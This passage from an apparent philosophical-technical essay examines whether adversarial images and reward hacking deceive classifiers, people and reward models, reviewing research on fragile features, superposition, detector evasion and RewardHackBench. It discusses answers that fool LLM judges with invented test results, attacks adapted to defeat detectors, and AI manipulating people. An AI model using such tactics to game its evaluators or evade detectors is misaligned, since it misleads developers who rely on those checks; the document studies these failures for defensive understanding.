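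LLM judges may be the easiest evaluators to assess in this way, because developers write instructions for them. If the developers tell the judge to treat any test results reported in an answer as accurate, they have designed the system to rely on those reports. An answer with invented test results would then mislead the developers through the judge, regardless of whether the judge's activations registered that the results were invented. If the developers instead tell the judge to run the tests itself and ignore what the answer claims, invented results that still raise the grade have exploited a fault in the judge, because the developers did not design it to rely on them.

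## Experiments on what adversarial images change inside a classifier

The reliance test does not depend on what happens inside a classifier. Whether an adversarial image deceives the classifier itself depends partly on whether the perturbation works as evidence for the wrong label or is closer to tampering. It also depends on whether the attack changes only the final output or puts earlier layers into a false state as well.

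### Training on perturbed pictures

Before 2019, most researchers treated adversarial examples as aberrations that came from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or from chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

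E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ within the permitted limits:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 in each. The average then falls to −0.2, so a feature that normally favours the right class now favours the wrong one. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using such features, because they lower the loss just as well as features people can see.

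To test whether perturbations contain useful features, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and trucks. They altered each training picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that looked like a dog to people might therefore be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing that helped it classify ordinary pictures.

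The researchers chose the new labels in two ways, and ran the same experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

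Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of those training pictures was misleading. If every training picture of a dog were labelled "cat", a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call every ordinary dog a cat. The new network was still right on 43.7% of ordinary pictures, so it must have relied heavily on the perturbations.

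Many perturbations are therefore statistical evidence, because their patterns correlate with the class named in ordinary pictures. The last network's labels on CIFAR-10 were right 43.7% of the time, compared with a prior probability of 10%. By Skyrms's measure, a rough estimate of the patterns' information is therefore about log₂(0.437/0.1) = 2.1 bits in favour of the class named. When an attacker adds such a pattern to a picture of a dog, it misinforms in the same way as polish on a bad answer.

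The experiment does not show whether the patterns come from features of the cats, such as their fur texture, or from the carpets and sofas on which people photograph them. On Neander's theory, the network's state could represent the cat's appearance only in the first case.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the fragile features from the training data. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations for both. The altered picture kept mainly the features of the training picture that this network used. New networks trained on the altered pictures in the ordinary way were accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When the researchers used a standard network to make the pictures instead, the new networks were accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the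 data, not only from the training method.

### Replies to the experiment

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published replies to work by Ilyas and colleagues. In one, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that change a network's label but contain nothing a new network can use to classify ordinary pictures. They also fail to transfer, meaning that other networks do not mislabel them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples are bugs, and claim only that useful but fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples.

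Two altered pictures of a dog could therefore look the same to people and receive the same wrong label, although only one contains evidence for "cat". Whether an attack transfers, meaning that it also works on other networks, gives some indication of which picture contains that evidence. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on their relabelled pictures, and attacks on the original network transferred most often to the types that learned most from those pictures. We would expect this if attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features.

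Another reply, from Gabriel Goh, considered whether altering a dog picture towards "cat" might add a trace of the ordinary, robust features of cats, which a new network could learn from instead. Goh found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy when the new labels were random. It less plausibly explains the results with fixed labels, because there the robust features mostly pointed to the wrong class.

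Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful, fragile feature is too broad. It includes what he called containments, which mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The combined feature predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse it by changing only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but point out that a new network could not have learned to classify ordinary pictures from changes to the useless part.

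*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, which judges a feature's usefulness by how well it serves under different kinds of training, not just in learning to classify from labels. That is a reasonable test of whether a pattern reflects something important about cats, but the evidence condition requires less. A pattern can be evidence even if it helps with only one task, just as someone who plants a footprint has planted evidence even if it helps a detective with only one question.

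### Artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can predict a label without being a real feature of the object. Signal-processing engineers distinguish artefacts from both signal and noise. The recording or processing method introduces artefacts, but they can still be informative. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun is and how bright it is, but its shape depends on both the lens and the sun.

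Another of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves. If the signal jumps, the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot is a reliable sign of where the jump is, but anyone who mistakes it for part of the signal will be wrong about the signal's height there.

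Buckner thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that deep networks produce useful artefacts of this kind, but he warns against assuming that every pattern people cannot see is an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see vivid markings on plumage that looks dull to us. Whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want from it. The director J.J. Abrams, for example, put hundreds of lens flares into a *Star Trek* film to suggest a bright future.

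He suggests separating artefacts from real features by studying which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether quite different methods find the same patterns, and testing whether people can use a pattern to control what it predicts. Attacks transfer between types of network, which is some evidence that the patterns are not artefacts of one design. But networks that share basic operations could share artefacts too.

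If the patterns are artefacts, it is harder to tell whether a perturbation is evidence or tampering, as another of Buckner's examples illustrates. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else then, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

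Suppose a prankster gave him an aura at home with a flashing lamp, and he somehow concluded that he was in the forest. By the statistical standard, the prankster gave him excellent evidence. But the prankster did it by triggering a malfunction in his visual cortex, which sounds more like drugging someone than forging a document. The evidence condition doesn't clearly settle this case, or the similar case of an attack that exploits a useful artefact.

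### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store information. Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a sum of features. They use the word more narrowly than Ilyas and colleagues do, to mean a direction in the space of possible activations. One direction might represent fur and another wheels. A layer of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a classifier that computes scores for 1,000 categories from 512 numbers.

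The overlap has a cost. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network's reading for feature j is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The second term is interference from other features. It is usually small, because few features are present in any one picture. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with the direction for "gibbon" by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the "gibbon" reading. This can happen even if the picture contains nothing that looks like a gibbon or normally goes with one.

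Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is rarely present, so the researchers controlled it by changing how often features appeared in the data. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one comparison, the features of a standard network interfered with one another about twice as much as those of a robust one.

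The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody has a complete list of the features they represent. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. Rebuilding the activations should be harder when there is more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt them better in adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that these versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to measure how that affected its vulnerability.

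Stevinson and colleagues devised a task in which the right answer is known even after an attack, which avoids the difficulty of deciding what an altered photograph really shows. Each class has its own set of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The network must squeeze k classes through a layer of only m numbers. If a matrix W maps the inputs to that layer, and w_s and w_t are the output weights for the original class and the attacker's target, the most effective small perturbation is

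δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The researchers compared this prediction with attacks found by projected gradient descent, a standard search that repeats small steps of the kind used in the fast gradient sign method. The predicted and actual attack directions had an average cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When m equalled k, so that no two classes had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, and an attack could change the network's answer only by changing the correct answer as well.

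The way networks arrange their features also explains why attacks transfer between them. Separately trained networks arranged their features in similar ways when certain inputs tended to occur together in the training data. When inputs were unrelated, 5% of successful attacks on one network also worked on another. The figure was 33% when inputs occurred in pairs and 98% when a pattern of correlation linked all the classes.

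The results were more mixed with vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers used the output weights to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For example, one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". In networks that had to represent the ten classes with two numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects. In networks that had ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. That correlation was calculated from successful attacks, so the ten-number networks were vulnerable too, even though interference at the output predicted little about the attacks. The two-number networks classified only 59% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-number networks.

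A network may compress its classes even when its architecture doesn't force it to. In vision transformers with no narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a routine training method that keeps weights small, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim it is necessary.

An attack that works through interference fits the evidence condition poorly. In the task with known answers, part of the perturbation is real evidence for the target class, though not enough to make that class correct. The rest changes inputs that belong to other classes, which affect the target's score only because the network stores the classes in overlapping directions. Stevinson and colleagues add that ordinary data do not activate features in the combinations these attacks use, so the network could not have learned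 to associate those combinations with the target class.

Yet the network's reading for the target class is too high, and that reading is normally a good guide to whether a picture shows the class. If the reading represents the class, the network misrepresents the picture, even though the attacker supplied little evidence for the class. An attack can therefore produce a false internal signal without meeting the evidence condition.

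An explanation based on superposition must account for the relabelling experiment, in which new networks learned something useful from perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that attacks activate combinations of individually useful features, which a new network can learn from. If they are right, the perturbations contain evidence, but not necessarily for the label that the attacker wanted.

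### Attacks on inner layers

Most attacks aim only at the label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at a network's inner layers. They took a source picture I_s, such as a car, and an unrelated guide picture I_g, such as a dog, and looked for

argmin_I ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖², subject to ‖I − I_s‖_∞ < δ

where φₖ(I) is the list of activations that picture I produces at layer k, and δ limits the change to any pixel value. With a limit of 10 out of 255, the altered car still looked like the same car, and the researchers could find no visible trace of the dog.

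The experiments altered a source picture so that its activations resembled those of a guide picture, usually in a layer of 4,096 numbers near the end of Caffenet, an early image classifier. In 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered picture the source's label, and in 95 it gave the guide's. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide shared the same three training pictures with the most similar activations. By two statistical measures, the altered picture's activations also looked typical of natural pictures like the guide.

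Pictures reconstructed from the activations at lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide, so the internal error began partway through the network. Attacks aimed at the label left much more of the original processing in place. In the targeted layer, the units active for a label attack overlapped by 39% with those active for the source, compared with 12% for the new attack.

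These results are the closest so far to a false signal. Activations that normally occur for pictures of dogs occur for a picture of a car, and later layers use them to produce the label "dog". According to some theories, what an activation represents depends on its function. On those theories, the network has misrepresented the car if training gave those activations the function of indicating dogs.

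Similar activations alone don't show that a network has been fooled. The researchers repeated the attack on copies of Caffenet with random weights. In both the trained network and one of the random ones, the attack moved the activations about 88% of the way from the source to the guide. The random network's states never had the function of indicating anything, so it cannot have mistaken a car for a dog. The attack's success on a network that never had the chance to learn which patterns go with dogs also counts against treating the perturbation as evidence.

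Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found a different pattern when they attacked the final label, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Before the attack, they trained a linear probe on each layer of ResNet152, a much deeper classifier, to predict a picture's CIFAR-10 class. Under attack, the probes remained nearly as accurate at all but the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's class rose only in those last layers. If the attack changed the network's label from "dog" to "car", the probes on earlier layers mostly still predicted "dog".

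A probe could still extract the correct class from the intermediate representations, which is a safer description than the paper's wording that they "still see a dog". The information about the dog resembles an unused signal, since it was present in the activations but did not determine the label. The analogy isn't exact, because the last layers compute the label from the earlier ones and must get their information about ordinary dogs from them.

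A further experiment suggests that the later layers do not depend on exactly the same information that the probes use. When the researchers attacked the probe on a middle layer, its accuracy fell to zero, but the probes on late layers remained largely accurate. If the later layers had depended on the same information as the middle probe, the accuracy of the late probes should have collapsed too.

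In contrast, the attacks by Sabour and colleagues on an inner layer also changed the layers after it, probably because they had a different goal. Sabour and colleagues tried to match every activation in a layer to the guide image's, which left little information about the source image for later layers to use. An attacker trying to defeat a probe only has to push one weighted sum above another, and can leave most of the other information in the layer unchanged. The networks also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

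### Detecting attacks from activations

If an attack changes the label but leaves correct information in earlier layers, disagreement between layers could serve as a warning. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest this, and they also built a defence that combines the predictions of many layers, so that an attacker has to change them all. Their networks did well against AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, but that does not show how the defence would fare against someone who had studied it.

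Earlier attempts at detection had failed for this reason. By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to detect adversarial inputs, assuming that these inputs differ intrinsically from natural images. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of these methods, from seven papers, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Many of the methods missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about the detector, and all ten failed when the attacker did.

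An attacker adapts to a detector by penalizing perturbations whose detector score suggests an attack, so the search for a perturbation avoids whatever the detector responds to. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples belonged only to the attacks those researchers had tried.

Whether a classifier's internal signal is false, unused or missing depends on the attack as well as on the classifier. Suppose three attacks each make the same network label the same photograph of a panda "gibbon". In the first, a detector can tell from the network's activations that someone has altered the picture, so the activations contain a warning that the label does not reflect. In the second, the attacker adapts so that the detector no longer responds. The signal is then missing for this detector, although a different one might still find something.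 In the third, the attacker matches an inner layer's activations to those from a real gibbon picture, so that layer contains a false signal.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to count how many features were active in ResNet18 for 100,000 unaltered images and for attacked ones. In the last stage they examined, the average rose from 126 to 351 with projected gradient descent, but only to 128 with the simpler fast gradient sign method. They interpret the large increase as a sign that attacks exploit interference between features. They did not propose using it to detect attacks, and anyone who wanted to do so would have to test it against an attacker who also tries to keep the number of active features low.

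## Whether images built against classifiers also mislead people

People have beliefs, so an adversarial image could fool a person in the ordinary sense. If the same image misled people and classifiers in the same way, the case for saying that it literally fools both would be stronger. Several groups of researchers have therefore shown people images designed to attack classifiers.

Suppose someone presses a button marked "cat" when she sees an altered photograph of a dog. The photograph may have looked to her like a cat. She may have seen a dog but guessed that a machine would answer "cat". Or she may have come to believe that the photograph shows a cat. She has a false belief only in the last case, but she would press the same button in all three.

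### Misperceiving and being deceived

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that a person can misperceive something without having a false belief about it. Someone who has measured the two lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Only someone who trusted how the lines looked would be misled into believing that their lengths differ.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare such illusions with adversarial examples. One explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that people who live in very rectangular surroundings learn to expect box-like shapes. The researchers suggest that illusions and adversarial examples both exploit mechanisms that work well on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones. If they are right, an adversarial image may cause something like misperception in a classifier, but the comparison gives no reason to think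 it causes anything like a false belief.

Experiments on people don't always separate what they see from what they believe, either. *The Art of Deception* (2024) describes model-generated pictures in which two patches of the same colour are meant to look different. Fifteen observers said the patches differed in 64% of cases. An observer who suspected an illusion could have answered "identical" even if the patches looked different, so the figure may reflect observers' beliefs as well as what they saw.

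### Brief exposures

In the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people saw each image for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image, for example as a cat or a dog. The researchers had designed the alterations to mislead ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the human eye does. The alterations changed colour values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

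As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by the same seven researchers and four others, reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control (95% confidence interval).

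People might make more mistakes simply because the perturbation hides parts of the animal. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also used images for which neither answer was right, such as an airplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time in all three pairs of categories, which would not have happened if the perturbation had only made the images harder to see.

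The researchers conclude that they "really did fool the time-limited human". They reason that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label, so the alteration had not changed what the image showed. This is a good argument that people who were shown a dog and answered "cat" made a mistake, but they may have been guessing after an unclear glimpse rather than believing they saw a cat. The airplane trials are even weaker evidence about belief, because there was no button for "airplane".

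Veerabadran and colleagues also ran the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for the attacked images and 8.9% for the controls. They acknowledge that some of the effect in the timed experiment might therefore come from the perturbation obscuring important parts of the image.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to "think like a machine". Across eight experiments, they showed 1,800 people recruited online images that classifiers had labelled in surprising ways. In all but one experiment, participants tried to work out which label the machine had given. The first experiments used 48 of the "fooling images" that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Participants choosing between the machine's label and a random one picked the machine's 74% of the time.

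In the remaining experiment, the researchers simply asked "What is this?" and offered 48 labels. They reported that 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. A participant counted as agreeing if she matched the machine on only two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on exactly one image counted too. By that measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often people chose the machine's label on average:

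| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like images: match one of eight to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
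| Altered handwritten digits: choose from nine | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered near one corner: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the machine about equally often whether they were guessing its label or saying what the image was. This doesn't show that they saw what the machine's label named, because both tasks made them choose from the same 48 labels. Someone who has to label an abstract pattern may pick "baseball" because it has red lines, without thinking that it shows a baseball.

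Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the alternative labels. They showed 200 people ten fooling images, each with four labels. Half the participants chose among labels that could all fit the image, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a bright orange curve that the network classified as a volcano. The other half saw the network's label with random alternatives. Average agreement with the network was 28.5% in the first group, barely above the 25% expected by chance, and 49.8% in the second. The network had assigned its label over 99% confidence with all 1,000 categories available.

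The researchers also tested images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the labels were competitive. On a set of static-like images that the researchers generated themselves, people did no better than chance. These experiments suggest that people who guess a machine's label often rely on a colour or shape that fits many objects. They give little evidence that people misperceive the images as the objects in the networks' labels, and even less that people believe those labels.

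### Small biases with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for weaker effects by showing people two altered copies of the same photograph, side by side, for as long as they liked. For example, participants might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. Three experiments used this kind of comparison, with 389, 396 and 389 participants. The limit on how much any colour value could change ranged from 2 to 16 out of 255.

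In all three experiments, people chose the image that the attack favoured more often than chance. The average bias was 5 to 7 percentage points in the experiment that used two different target classes, as in the omelette example. With the smallest alterations, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance and 85.3% for a network that had not been used to design the alterations.

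The bias is small, but a preference for the clearer or more distorted image does not easily explain it, because asking about the other class, such as which omelette looked more like a truck, changed people's choices about the same pair. Alterations from networks of quite different designs also biased people in the predicted direction. The researchers suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

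According to Elsayed and Mozer, people typically felt that their choice was arbitrary. Participants also made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even with the largest alterations. The perturbation influenced their answers without making them believe that the omelette was a cat, and apparently without making it look like one in the way that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer than the other.

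### Attacks made with robust networks

Much larger effects appeared when researchers used adversarially trained networks to design the alterations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested 119 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". The researchers limited the perturbation δ to

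‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ 30

with each of the 150,528 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, this would change each value by about 0.08, or 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. By the same measure, two typical photographs are about 130 apart.

When the attack aimed only to remove the original label, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched it. When it aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made with ordinary networks had little effect. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, did not work either. Lengthening the exposure from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to the larger effects, so they did not depend on very brief viewing.

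The alterations also affected other networks trained in the same way, although perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to affect people as much. This is the best evidence so far that the same images can have similar effects on people and classifiers. But robust training may not be enough to make a network categorise images as people do, and the title of the recent paper by Reznik and colleagues says it "does not entail human-aligned categorization".

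It is less clear that anyone in the experiment made a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the unaltered photograph. That standard works for Elsayed and colleagues' images, which people with unlimited time still labelled correctly. But if an altered photograph of a dog looks like a crab to everyone, however long they look, it may have become a picture of a crab. When Gaziv and colleagues applied their method to random noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time. Those images had no original object to misidentify, so seeing a crab in one is no more a mistake than seeing a crab in a drawing.

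If an attacker alters an image so that a classifier labels it "crab", and people also see a crab, their agreement doesn't automatically strengthen the case that the image fools both. The more the image looks like a crab to people, the harder it is to say that the classifier is wrong to call it one. People could still be deceived about where the picture came from, for example if they believed that someone had photographed a crab, but "crab" might be the right label for what it shows.

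### Appearance and judgement in a classifier

Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier cannot express this distinction, because it must output the label that fits best. If it labels a round golden blob "bagel", the output could mean that the blob is a bagel, or only that "bagel" fits better than the other labels, in which case the label may well be right.

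Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that probes on a network's earlier layers could still predict the original class after an attack had changed the final label. If we treat the earlier layers as showing how the image appears to the network and the final label as its judgement, this is the reverse of what happens with the Müller-Lyer illusion, where people who have measured the lines still see them as unequal but know they are the same length.

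A larger system could come closer to being deceived. Suppose developers add a detector for altered images and a controller that ignores the classifier's label whenever the detector flags an image. The classifier might still label an altered panda "gibbon", but the system would not act on that label, just as the person with the ruler does not act on how the lines look. An attack that also evaded the detector would make the system act on the wrong label. That would be more like deceiving a person than causing an illusion, though it would not show that the system had beliefs.

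A person can distinguish how an image looks to them from what they judge it to be, but a classifier on its own has only one final output. If we called that output its belief, every misclassification would be a false belief, including one caused by a blurred photograph.

### Fair comparisons

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish performance from competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that a system's performance may not reflect its underlying abilities if people and machines are tested under different conditions. A network receives exact pixel values, whereas people see an image on a screen through eyes of limited sensitivity. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they note that such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel on a monitor.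 A person's failure to notice one may therefore be due to the limits of her eyes or the screen rather than to how she recognises objects.

The way researchers ask the question can also hide similarities between people and classifiers. Lepori and Firestone argue that people often perceive more than they can describe. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex cannot describe a line's orientation but can answer correctly when made to choose between "horizontal" and "vertical". On this view, forced choices are a reasonable way to test what people have registered. But people can register something without believing it, so a more sensitive test can reveal a shared response to an image without showing that the image deceived anyone.

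Dujmović and colleagues don't think that limited eyesight is the main explanation. They point to attacks that change an image's colours or an object's pose, which people can easily see but ignore. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people looked at photographs covered by geometric masks. The researchers had chosen a mask that was especially effective against some classifiers, but the participants' average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty.

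Unequal tests can also exaggerate similarities between people and networks. When Zhou and Firestone's participants chose between two labels, they could succeed by ruling out an obviously wrong one, while the network had chosen from 1,000. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that researchers' human point of view can bias how they interpret such comparisons.

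Dujmović and colleagues accept that adversarial images can influence people, but stress that ordinary attacks have small effects. In the brief-exposure experiment, people's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points, while networks misclassified the images with high confidence. Veerabadran and colleagues reply that even a weak influence on individuals could be reliable across a population. One of them, Sohl-Dickstein, writes in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) that he worries about AI systems manipulating people in this way.

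A bias of two percentage points could matter to an advertiser who shows an image to millions of people, even if none of them forms a false belief about what it depicts. To test for such a belief, researchers would have to ask people more than which label they prefer. Someone who took a dog for a cat should also expect it to meow and be surprised to hear it bark.

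## What scalar reward models register about outputs they overrate

A scalar reward model outputs only one number per answer, so researchers can't question it further, as they could a person who had looked at an altered photograph. They have to look in its activations for any sign that it registered the flaw in an answer it overrated.

### A benchmark of matched answers

Liu and colleagues tested reward models on their benchmark RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair respond to the same question, but one of them has one of 13 types of flaw. The questions for 784 pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised these questions and the sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each sound answer to introduce a flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from the existing benchmark LLMBar.

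The final test used 967 held-out pairs. Eight reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of them. The largest model was less accurate than two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The results varied much more by kind of flaw. When the flawed answer reversed which party bears the burden of proof, six of the eight models scored the sound answer higher in every pair. When it left out one element of a legal test, the same six scored the sound answer higher in only 57% to 79% of pairs. These models' scores therefore reflect some errors of substance, even when the answers are otherwise similar. Omissions may be harder for them to detect because the remaining text can still be true and consistent.

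A correct ranking doesn't always show that a reward model detected the flaw. In one pair, a tenant with broken heating asks about withholding rent. The flawed answer supports its advice with an invented Pennsylvania case, while the sound answer cites no cases. A reward model that gave lower scores to any answer with citations would rank this pair correctly, and one that gave such answers higher scores would rank it wrongly, both without detecting that the case was invented.

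### Editing the reward head

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the rankings by changing only the reward head. For each model, they picked the three or four kinds of legal flaw it handled worst in a separate set of training pairs. For each kind, they took the pairs in which the model had scored the flawed answer higher, and averaged the differences between the hidden states:

v = average of (h_flawed − h_sound), rescaled to length 1

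This gives one direction per kind of flaw. They then removed the part of the reward head w that lies along these directions:

w_new = w − α · P · w

Here P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the span of the directions, and α is the strength of the edit. The rest of the network stays the same, so every answer keeps its original hidden state.

The paper reports that, on new pairs with the targeted flaws, the edit raised the rate of correct rankings by an average of 21.1 percentage points, though its results for the individual models average about 24 points. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, rising from 46% to 83%. The researchers also tried the reverse approach, holding the head fixed and training the rest of the network on the same training pairs mixed with general preference data. The better of two versions did 13.7 points worse than the edit.

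In a toy example of the edit, the hidden state has two numbers, for quality and polish, and the head gives each a weight of 1. A good answer with the state (2, 1) scores 3, and a hacked answer with the state (0, 4) scores 4.

The difference between the two states is d = (−2, 3). The head's component along this difference is

(w · d / d · d) × d = (1/13) × (−2, 3) = (−0.15, 0.23)

Subtracting this component raises the weight on quality and lowers the weight on polish:

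| Edit | Weights on quality and polish | Good answer | Hacked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Component removed (α = 1) | 1.15 and 0.77 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 1.25 times the component removed (α = 1.25) | 1.19 and 0.71 | 3.10 | 2.85 |

The edit multiplies the hacked answer's lead by 1 − α, where α is the edit's strength. The lead therefore falls from 1 to 0 at α = 1 and to −0.25 at α = 1.25, and any strength above 1 puts the good answer ahead. The same holds for the average lead in the real training pairs from which the researchers computed each direction. They chose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edit was bound to reverse that average lead, whatever the hidden states represented.

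The algebra does not guarantee that the edit will work on new pairs. Each direction came from only 3 to 20 pairs, and the hidden states contain between 1,024 and 6,144 numbers. The edit could work on new pairs only because the same kind of flaw tended to shift the hidden state in a similar direction. This is good evidence that the last layer contained information separating many of the overrated answers from the sound ones, and that the original head did not weight this information correctly to rank them.

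### What the directions represent

It doesn't follow that the reward models had registered that these answers were bad. That conclusion would be right in the toy example, because the first number represents quality by stipulation. But suppose the first number instead counts caveats, such as "likely" or "in most cases", and the second measures how assertive the answer sounds. The sound answer again has the state (2, 1), and an answer stripped of its caveats has the state (0, 4). The edit produces the same scores, although this model has no estimate of quality. The people who labelled the answers supplied the knowledge that a legal answer is worse without its caveats.

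The procedure would work equally well with the labels reversed. Someone could take pairs in which the model correctly scored the sound answer higher, call the sound answers "hacked", and compute a new head that favours the flawed ones. Liu and colleagues' directions, like a successful probe, show that the hidden states differ, but not that the model treats the difference as a difference in quality.

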